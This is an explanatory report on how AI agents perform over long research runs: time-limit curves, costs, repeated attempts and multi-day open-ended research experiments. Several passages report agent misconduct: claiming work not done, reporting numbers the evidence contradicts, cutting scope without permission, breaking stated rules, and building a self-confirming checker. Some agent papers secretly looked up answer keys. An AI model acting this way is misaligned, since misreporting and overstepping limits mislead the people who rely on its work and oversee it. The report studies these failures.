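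Cole and colleagues drew more informative curves by running six models separately at each of eight time limits, from 1/128 of the full limit to the full limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 5 points (out of 100) each time the limit doubled. The gain per hour therefore falls as the limit grows, although progress looks steady on a chart that gives each doubling the same width. Going from one hour to two adds about 5 points per extra hour, while going from four hours to eight adds only about 1.25.

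Doubling the time limit raised the two Claude models' scores by only about 2 points at the shortest limits, but by about 10 at the longest. More time might have raised their scores further. On the aircraft task, raising the limit from 8 to 16 hours added another 10.8 points for Claude Opus 5.5. But on two other tasks, the score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by only 2 in the last quarter. A fresh run that continued the work for one more hour added half a point.

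### What the last hour costs

The later hours of a run are also the most expensive. Li, Li and colleagues estimated spending from the number of tokens each model used:

| Hour of the run | Share of spending | Share of solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% | $90 |
| Third | 51% | 21% | $708 |

The cost rises because the harness sends the model a longer record at every step. If each step added the same amount of text and the harness always sent the whole record, the hundredth step would cost a hundred times as much as the first. With the same number of steps in each hour, the three hours would account for about 11%, 33% and 56% of the total cost. The measured shares are close to these, at 18%, 31% and 51%. Actual bills would rise less steeply, because the estimates leave out the discount that providers give for text they have processed before.

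Depending on the model, 83% to 99% of this money went to tasks the model never solved. Astra spent an average of $664 per failed task and $101 per solved task.

Stopping every run after an hour would have saved about four-fifths of the spending but lost 42% of the solutions. It would be better to stop only the runs that were going to fail, but they are hard to identify. Among runs that failed after using the full three hours, simple statistics such as how often the agent repeated a command did not reliably show which had made more progress. The money spent on unsuccessful runs was also not all wasted, since their average score kept rising after the first hour.

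### Why a curve flattens

An agent may run out of known techniques. Li, Yang and colleagues examined 252 solutions, the best from each model on each task. The largest group, 44%, added several established optimizations to a standard approach. Only three qualified as new approaches after a manual review. If an agent improves a program by applying one familiar technique after another, its score will rise quickly and then level off when few are left.

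Some models get close to their best score much sooner than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first tested version scored 84% of the model's eventual best, and later versions improved little. GPT-5.5's first version scored only 45% of its eventual best, but later versions closed nearly half of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

A curve also flattens when the agent decides it has finished. In PaperBench, o1 scored 13.2% when it could stop at any time, and 24.4% when the harness kept it working and told it to proceed piece by piece. Agents in 2026 still stop too early. In one Infrathon task, GLM 5.3 Flash declared its work complete, then improved its score by 25% after the harness told it to continue. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes six-day research runs in which both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

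Another cause is that the agent's tests stop revealing what is wrong. In OWE-Bench, agents develop their solutions on provided examples and are scored on hidden cases. Solutions scored an average of 18 points higher on the examples than on the hidden cases. When the researchers gave finished runs another hour and told the agents to check every change against the examples, the hidden scores didn't improve. Of the runs whose hidden scores fell during that hour, nearly nine in ten scored the same or higher on the examples, so the example scores gave those agents no sign of the decline.

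More time can make an agent's results worse if it is working in the wrong direction. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task of estimating redshift, which astronomers use to work out how far away galaxies are. When the agent had the least information about the task, a larger budget lowered its score from −0.43 to −0.71, probably because it pursued a wrong approach further. With somewhat more information, a larger budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With full information, every run reached the reference score and the budget made no difference.

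Extra time helps most when the agent needs to run experiments to find the answer. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writes tasks that have to be suitably difficult for another model. It can only find out how difficult a draft is by running that model on it, then adjusting the draft. Kimi K3 scored 0.18 with 45 minutes and 0.54 with 180. Thinking harder couldn't have made up for the shorter time, because the agent needed the test results.

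### One long run or several short ones?

If agents level off, it might be better to divide the time among several fresh attempts. Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks. They compared one full-length run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total GPU time. The long run won 9 of the 12 comparisons.

The size of the task mattered again. On single operations, the best of four short runs averaged 103% of the long run's score. On tasks that covered a whole system, it averaged only 77%, probably because a quarter of the time is too little to build and tune a large system. The model also mattered, as Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, and all three wins for the short runs came from Opus 5.5.

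Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs in a randomized test on five tasks. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length run. Making two half-length runs and submitting the one that did better on the visible examples narrowed the gap to 5.7 points. Even a perfect choice between the two would have left a gap of 3.4 points. The full-length run's margin was 13 points on a model-training task, while two of the five tasks ended in a tie.

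Given these results, RE-Bench's method may suit current agents less well than it suited those of 2024, which seem to have lost little by starting again every half hour or two hours. Researchers who tested a current agent only on short attempts could seriously underestimate what it achieves in a day on a large task.

Repeated attempts are still useful for unreliable models. In the 36-task study, the best and worst models' average scores differed by 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale, but their best scores from three attempts differed by only 0.12. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not on every attempt.

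### Does experience help?

A long run may help an agent by letting it learn from its earlier attempts. To test this, Li, Yang and colleagues stopped each run near the middle and continued it in two ways from the same program. They let the agent keep its conversation and notes in one continuation, and erased both, along with any comments in the code, in the other. They then compared the next version of the program from each continuation.

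Six of the seven models scored 0.04 to 0.15 points higher with their experience. Kimi K2.7 Code did slightly worse on average because a few incomplete versions scored zero, but experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. Agents benefited by avoiding approaches that had already failed and reusing settings that had worked. They did worse when they kept a false conclusion or continued refining a solution that couldn't get any better. The stateless agents described earlier did well without their old conversations, but their harness gave them an organized summary of past results, which this experiment removed.

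The researchers also had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.09, largely because its lessons emphasized checking its work, and it stopped submitting solutions that scored zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell by 0.02. Even strong models misapplied their lessons. Opus 4.7, for example, spent six rounds trying to save time by storing earlier results, although the inputs in the new task rarely repeated.

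The value of such experience also depends on the time available. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its experience of earlier, related tasks. As the budget grew from 15 to 60 minutes per task, experience gave the model a bigger head start but a smaller final advantage. With more time, an agent that started fresh could rediscover much of what the experienced one had already learned.

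### When the leader changes

In both studies with people, the agents started faster and the people overtook them later. The same now happens between AI models. In Infrathon, GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the halfway point. In OWE-Bench, Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the end. On the scientific tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), Astra had solved 50% after ten minutes and Fable 26%, but Fable took the lead after about half an hour. People are therefore not alone in overtaking late, and an agent that works slowly but keeps improving could overtake a person.

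The deadline an AI system is given can change its score. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the aircraft task. It scored 14.3 points higher when given eight hours, although most of those runs finished within four. When given four hours, it often stopped after about one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar effect with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose score at a given point in a run depended on how much total time it was told it had.

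An agent's score partway through a long run can differ from the score it would have reached with a shorter deadline. PaperBench's early scores for o1 come from snapshots of a 36-hour run. If o1 had been told it had only an hour, its score after that hour might have been higher or lower. The same is true of people, who would probably spend the first hours of a one-day job differently from the first hours of a four-week job.

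### What would be a fair match?

A comparison over equal clock time partly measures the speed of the computers that run the model. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, one step took an average of 23 seconds for MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds for Hunyuan hy4. Hy4 needed fewer steps per solution than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have ranked ninth among the 15 models with a one-hour limit. With three hours, it ranked fourth. A longer run also doesn't necessarily produce more useful work. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents worked on open research problems, and the two with the longest typical runs (19.5 and 13.9 hours) produced some of the weakest results. This mostly reflects differences between the models, so it doesn't show that extra time hurt them.

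Researchers could instead give both sides the same money or the same number of attempts. In the invented example below, people average 60 in an eight-hour attempt and an agent averages 50, with standard deviations of 15 and 10. A person costs $100 an hour, and the agent costs $100 per attempt.

| Match | People | Agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal clock time, one attempt each | 60 | 50 | Person |
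| Equal cost, $800 each | One attempt: 60 | Best of eight: 64 | Agent |
| Equal attempts, eight each | Best of eight: 81 | Best of eight: 64 | People |

The equal-cost match is the most useful for a laboratory deciding how to spend its money, but the agent wins it only if someone can identify the best of its eight attempts. If the laboratory picks one at random, the expected score is 50 again. The equal-attempts match is a better test of skill, but the people cost $6,400 and the agent $800. Clock time is also ambiguous for agents, since eight copies can work in parallel and finish in the same eight hours as one.

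The size of the budget can matter as much as whether the comparison matches hours or money. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost about $400. If a machine learning PhD costs $50 an hour, the same money buys eight hours of work, and at that point o1 was still ahead. With $1,600, the person could work for 32 hours and would be ahead, while o1 could run for 48 hours but would make little progress after the first. This calculation overstates what people achieve for the money, because their curve follows the best of three attempts and a laboratory would have to pay for all three.

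## What happens when AI agents do open-ended research for days or weeks?

In scored tasks, an agent can usually check whether its latest version is better than the last. Open-ended research has no such check, so the researcher has to decide which idea deserves a week of work and when to give up on it. An agent can make these decisions badly even if it can keep working without getting tired.

### Two unpublished papers, six days each

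*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, introduces a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

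The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other was about an alarm that detects when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

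For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for GPUs and open access to the internet. It had five days, which the researchers extended to six. The authors of the original papers rejected both results:

| | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
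| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the practical work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the harness. This surprised the researchers' collaborators because 9 of the 11 who gave a prediction before the runs had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early approaches.

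### What the logs showed

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration, covering three methods. After the first method gave some basic positive results, the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that the model's internal signals could not provide such an alarm. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

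The agents rejected ideas based on small experiments with artificial or hand-picked data, which can easily miss a real effect. Suppose two of an agent's six ideas would work. If each test has a 30% chance of detecting an idea that works, the agent will reject both good ideas 49% of the time (0.7²). With an 80% chance, that falls to 4%. The agents also tested their boldest ideas first, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting idea.

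Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in pilot runs and tried to prevent it by requiring the agent to explore for 48 hours before writing. A subagent, which the main agent starts for a separate job, could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, but the rule did not solve the problem.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, so money was not the constraint. They could check their spending and remaining time at any time, and the researchers had encouraged them to use the whole budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

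That reviewer was a subagent that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. They rarely started again by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach. When outside AI review tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

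The personality agent did respond to some criticism. After a bad first review, it ran stronger experiments, one of which overturned its main claim. It also spent nine hours of the extra day testing a new method, which failed. It tested and abandoned particular claims, but it never fundamentally changed the project's direction.

The agents also ignored instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review. One agent never used its $60 credit for the best outside review tool. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run, then stopped following them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction, since a summary may drop a rule the agent won't need for another three days.

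To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better by using real data that had changed over time, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The common fault therefore seems to be poor planning of time and money, which can lead an agent to spend too much as well as too little.

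### What two rejections can show

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that their core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They released the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check their judgment. The task also required a paper, with no option to report that the question remained open, which may have encouraged the alarm agent to present a string of failures as a finding.

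Conference reviews are unreliable even for papers written by humans. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. That much inconsistency could easily change the decision on a borderline paper, but neither of these papers was borderline.

The more serious gap is that no human newcomer attempted the same questions in six days. The original research took months, and a capable doctoral student might also fail to write a conference paper in under a week. The scores therefore show that the agents fell short of a professional standard, but not that people would do better in the same time. The faults in the logs are easier to interpret, because a person with repeated rejections and most of the budget left would have good reason to try something else.

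### Fifteen follow-up papers

*Into the Unknown* relies less on a reviewer's taste because scientists set the requirements in advance. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed a total of 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what each would need to contain to succeed. One follow-up was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agents could see all the requirements and had no time limit.

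In early trials, agents often ended their session without a complete submission. The researchers therefore had the harness relaunch each agent up to five times and tell it to assess the state of its work. The harness stopped relaunching an agent once the agent judged its submission complete.

Nine agents produced 135 submissions this way. Only one contained everything the scientists had asked for, and none met all the requirements for honesty, completeness and scientific success. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done.

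By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented results. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. The honesty requirements in *Into the Unknown* also cover careless mismatches, so an agent can fail them without trying to deceive.

The researchers read the logs of 64 runs to find out why agents stopped too soon. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but wrote it up as a limitation or continued with a weaker solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

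One of these runs shows why relaunching an agent may not help. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four options at each of two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned experiments had never been scheduled. The agent trusted the checker each time it reviewed its work, so another relaunch would probably have ended the same way.

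Agents did no better on the papers they worked on for longer. This is weak evidence about whether more time helps, because agents probably both spend longer and do worse on harder papers.

A submission had to meet every scientific and completeness requirement to be valid. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the individual requirements but produced no valid submission. No scientist attempted the follow-ups under the same rules, so we don't know how often a person would pass. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, also judged the submissions.

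### 936 studies in twelve weeks

The largest experiment of this kind had 936 agents from 35 laboratories doing research side by side. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published in November. People chose the broad topics, set the budgets and supplied the hardware. The agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models, and most of the experiments were on small open language models.

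According to Times Higher Education, each agent typically led one study. Twelve weeks was therefore the length of the whole experiment and isn't a measure of how long an agent can pursue a single problem. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and that nobody has fully verified these reports.

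Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints from the same months, without knowing who had written which. The average scores out of 10 come from the Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigor | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
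| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. There is also reason to distrust the judges, who read only the text. In the same experiment, Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 setups for judging papers from the text alone, and all of them failed a simple check that used text with scrambled words.

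In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and referees. Its reviews show that a reader who sees only the text can miss whether a flaw has been fixed. The referees objected to a known flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. That is a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 63%, for a d′ of about 0.2, so the referees could barely tell flawed papers from repaired ones. They confused the two because the repaired papers openly discussed the weakness.

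Running the code was much more informative. When the agent editor read the code of three papers that were waiting for review, it found that one program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own paper, found leaked answers, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

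A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. These rates can't be extended to all 936 studies, because the tests covered only papers that referees had already criticized. The results suggest that high scores for rigor partly reflected careful writing.

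The agents were weakest at producing something new. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies on continual learning with 166 papers on the same subject from major conferences. They found that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The human papers also more often proposed a solution that beat the best existing one (76% against 11%). Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves, but did not solve it.

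This comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences select papers partly for novelty, and the agents' studies had not passed such a selection. Not all of the human preprints had passed one either, and the difference in novelty between them and the agents' studies was only 0.4 points. But that figure comes from the text-only judges, so it may understate the gap.

The agents were good at admitting mistakes. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Twelve weeks of work produced many separate findings, but the studies did not build on one another much. Chains of citations were no longer than expected by chance.

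### When success is easy to recognize

Agents do much better when they can measure success. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples from 2026. In April, Anthropic reported a limited comparison in which a group of agents found better ways than people did to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In May, Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. Both reports come from the companies that ran the agents, but others could check results of this kind.

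Software tasks with a clear end point are similar. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes an agent that built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with only two errors, one of which a person had to fix. That task also took many steps, and the agent used the same harness as the two rejected papers, with an older Claude model. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't explain why the research projects failed.

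A score also helps an agent to persist. On the speedrun, an agent can see that a change saved a tenth of a second, keep it and look for another until it runs out of ideas. The agents in the shadow evaluations also got feedback, because reviewers kept rejecting their papers. But a rejection doesn't show which of a dozen possible changes would lead to a better project, and the easiest response is to add a caveat.

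### Is the job too long, or the choice too hard?

An agent's judgment might deteriorate over a long project, or it might have been poor all along. Better memory or a fresh start should help if the project's long record is causing the poor judgment, but they won't help if the agent would make the same choice in the first hour.

Some of the failures do seem to result from the length of the task. Agents that acknowledged a rule on the first day and broke it later had evidently lost track of it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research attempts with older models and attributes the three that failed to causes including both fading memory of the project and a lack of scientific taste.

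But the most damaging decisions came early. The personality agent stopped exploring after five hours of a six-day run. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an agent that stopped even sooner. It could study any topic for up to three hours, but it listed two ideas, chose an exact calculation for a classic probability puzzle and finished in about 12 minutes. Models also did poorly when METR had them design evaluations or score philosophical arguments, although neither task requires days of continuous work.

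Several of these experiments include the mistake of treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. The alarm agent concluded from a few failed tests that no internal signal could work. In the 936-study experiment, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results contained this mistake. A person can make it in a single paragraph, so it is hard to attribute to the length of the work.

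In five hours, however, an agent may already have read and written more text than its context window can hold, so what is early by the clock is not necessarily early for the agent. The bug in OpenClaw gave Kirgis and colleagues some accidental evidence on this. It forced 14 restarts in the alarm run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The two papers were about equally bad, but two runs on different questions are at most weak evidence of how much losing context matters.

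A project's length can also matter even if the agent's judgment never declines, because each separate choice adds a risk of error, as each step does. An agent that makes each of eight important choices well 80% of the time has only a 17% chance of making all eight well. If it later reverses half of its bad choices, its chance of ending up with no bad choices rises to 43%. Failing to change course could therefore be as harmful as making bad choices, and would hardly show in a one-hour test with a single decision.

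To separate these explanations, researchers could save a project at the point where an agent is about to abandon an idea. They would give a short, accurate summary of the evidence to a fresh copy of the agent and to human researchers, and ask each to choose the next step. Experts who didn't know the source would then judge the choices. The invented figures below show the share of sound choices that each explanation might produce:

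| Who chooses | If the long record is to blame | If judgment is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 30% | 30% |
| Fresh copy with the summary | 70% | 30% |
| Human researchers with the summary | 75% | 75% |

The test would need a human group because a low score could also mean that the summary left out something important. It would also need many projects and saved decisions, since experts often disagree about what to try next. So far, judgment seems to be the larger problem, and longer tasks make it worse by adding more decisions and more chances to lose instructions.

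### Newer models and better harnesses

Kirgis and colleagues tested models that are no longer the best available, and their conclusions may soon be out of date. Results from *Into the Unknown* support this objection, because successive models from the same company did better on the same 15 problems:

| Model | Passed every honesty requirement | Share of other requirements met | Met at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success |
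|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 80% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 75% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 84% | 4 of 15 |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, honesty improved much more than scientific success did. This fits the prediction in the write-up of the 936 studies that stronger models would probably make fewer coding errors but that original questions would still depend on people. The prediction about original questions is less certain, because models improved so much within a year at designing evaluations for METR.

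The harness may matter as much as the model. A reader of the team's summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, pointed out that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough depend on the whole system. Most of the collaborators surveyed before the runs thought a better harness might rescue a failed project. But when the researchers had Claude Fable 5 redesign their harness using logs from the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

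Fujimura had more success with a detailed procedure. After the 12-minute run, later versions of the instructions required the agent to write at least twelve candidate questions, screen them for common faults and get a critique from another model. A reviewer model from a different company then reran each study before the agent revised it. In five consecutive runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, of up to 14 working hours each, the agent finished every paper without human research advice. The reviewer found problems of interpretation in every first draft, and the agent fixed them.

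AI reviewers that read only the final papers rated them at or near the level of a conference workshop, a lower standard than the main conference. No human expert graded the papers. The agent could also choose questions that suited its abilities, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to answer questions chosen by someone else. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5's results may not show what the newest models can do, because Anthropic limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

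## Does more working time add up to more research?

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time researcher works about 40 of them. An agent that ran without a break would work 4.2 times as many hours. Four such agents would together work 16.8 times as many, and sixteen would work 67.2 times as many.

These figures are an upper limit on the gain from constant work. A laboratory would reach that limit only if its agents always had something useful to do, never had to wait, and did as much in their last hour as in their first. Agents may also do more than a person in each hour, but they would have that speed advantage even if they worked the same hours as people.

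### Waiting for experiments

In much research, the next experiment depends on the result of the last one. Suppose a person works from nine to five on weekdays, while an agent works all the time. Each experiment takes the same time for both, and both need almost no time to read a result and start the next experiment.

| Length of each experiment | Person, experiments per week | Agent, experiments per week | Agent's advantage |
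|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 240 | 1,008 | 4.2 times |
| 6 hours | 10 | 28 | 2.8 times |
| 24 hours | 5 | 7 | 1.4 times |
| 1 week | 1 | 1 | None |

If each experiment takes six hours, a human researcher can start one at 9 a.m. and another at 3 p.m., then read the second result the next morning. An AI agent can start a new one every six hours, including at night and on weekends. If an experiment takes a week, the agent has nothing to do for most of that time.

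Extra agents would not help here, because nobody knows what to try next until the current experiment ends. Working all night therefore helps most when experiments are short and someone has to think between them. The NanoGPT speedrun belongs near the top of the table because a training run takes less than a minute and a half, while training a large commercial model takes weeks or months and belongs at the bottom.

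### How long OpenAI's agents work

In its September report, OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

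The October figure was 5.7, but it seems to be defined differently. According to Infobae, it counts agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, including weekends. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, that equals about 8.0 per working day (5.7 × 7/5). Agent time would then have grown about 2.6-fold in two months, compared with 1.8-fold if the two published numbers are compared directly. Infobae also reports that October's figure was 11 times May's.

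Neither figure shows whether the agents worked at night, because both are totals for all the agents a researcher uses. October's 5.7 agent-workdays come to 45.6 hours, which could mean two agents running almost around the clock or six running for most of an eight-hour day.

Many agents seem to stop for long periods, judging by how many run at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least 4 agents at the same time, and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. These peaks average at least 3.9 agents per researcher. If that many agents ran day and night, they would log 93 hours per calendar day, about twice the 45.6 hours in OpenAI's figure. An agent may stop because it has finished, because it needs an answer from a person, or because nobody has given it another job.

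An agent that spends all night repeating a failed command adds as many hours to the total as one that spends the night solving a problem. Some press reports still treated these hours as results. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* that the typical research employee's output has risen 124-fold since December. That figure makes sense only as a measure of how much text the agents write.

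The cost has risen even faster than the hours. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used about $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from about $7,000 to $23,000 between August and October. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000 per researcher, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

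The investor Tunguz compares this spending to paying for a second and third shift, since one agent running for 24 hours covers three eight-hour shifts. In his view, engineers then have to spend the morning fixing errors from the night before. If so, some of the agents' hours create more work for people.

### The parts that stay slow

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the speedup of a whole project when only part of it goes faster. If a project takes one unit of time and agents speed up a share f of the work by a factor of s, that share now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

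With s = 10, speeding up half the work makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up 80% of it makes the project 3.6 times as fast. The table below applies the formula to the hours at the start of this section, on the generous assumption that every extra hour is fully useful:

| Working time on the faster part | f = 50% | f = 80% | f = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times (one agent, no breaks) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
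| 16.8 times (four agents) | 1.9 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 67.2 times (sixteen agents) | 2.0 | 4.7 | 15.6 |
| No limit | 2 | 5 | 20 |

If agents can help with 80% of the work, going from four agents to sixteen makes the project only about 17% faster. With four agents, raising that share from 80% to 95% more than doubles the project's speed. Once most of the work is fast, a laboratory gains more from agents that can do new kinds of work than from agents that work longer.

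The slow parts also take up a growing share of the time as agents speed up the rest. If agents do 80% of a project ten times as fast, the other 20% grows to 71% of the shortened schedule. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a larger share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

Computing power is one of these bottlenecks. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work with Astra for security reasons. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for almost all of those GPUs. If the GPUs are already busy, an agent that works through the night can prepare more experiments but can't run more of them.

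Choosing what to work on is also still mostly a human job. High-level planning made up very little of the text OpenAI's agents wrote. Infobae reported that researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

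People also have to check the results. Some of the researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. A team with several projects can go only as fast as its slowest stage. If agents can prepare 200 experiments a week, but the computers can run only 60 and people can check only 25, the team gets 25 checked results a week. Doubling the agents' hours would not increase that number, but an agent that could check results reliably might raise it to 60.

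Agents have already relieved one bottleneck, which was getting help with broken experiments. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions for this, but attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. A change like this raises f in the formula, so treating f as fixed can underestimate what agents will eventually do. The formula also omits work that would have taken too much labor for anyone to attempt without agents.

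### More code, more experiments and how much more progress?

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) accepts that this does not mean 8 times as much research, but concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and no one else has checked his mathematics.

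One common economic model treats research output as proportional to the amount of code raised to a power that reflects how important code is. If that power is 1/3, 8 times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. This estimate depends heavily on Kwa's assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. If agents use twice as many lines as people for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

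Experiments are a closer measure of research than code. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, as researchers used Codex more. However, OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period, which could partly explain the record.

OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, iXBT reports. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024, though OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its version of the index than on the original.

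The 17% gain in progress can't be taken as the full result of using 11 times the agent hours, because most of the growth in hours came after May 2026 and the models that benefit from that work may not appear until 2027. METR points out that a model's capabilities lag behind the research that produced them. Still, OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than its figures for agent use, code and experiments.

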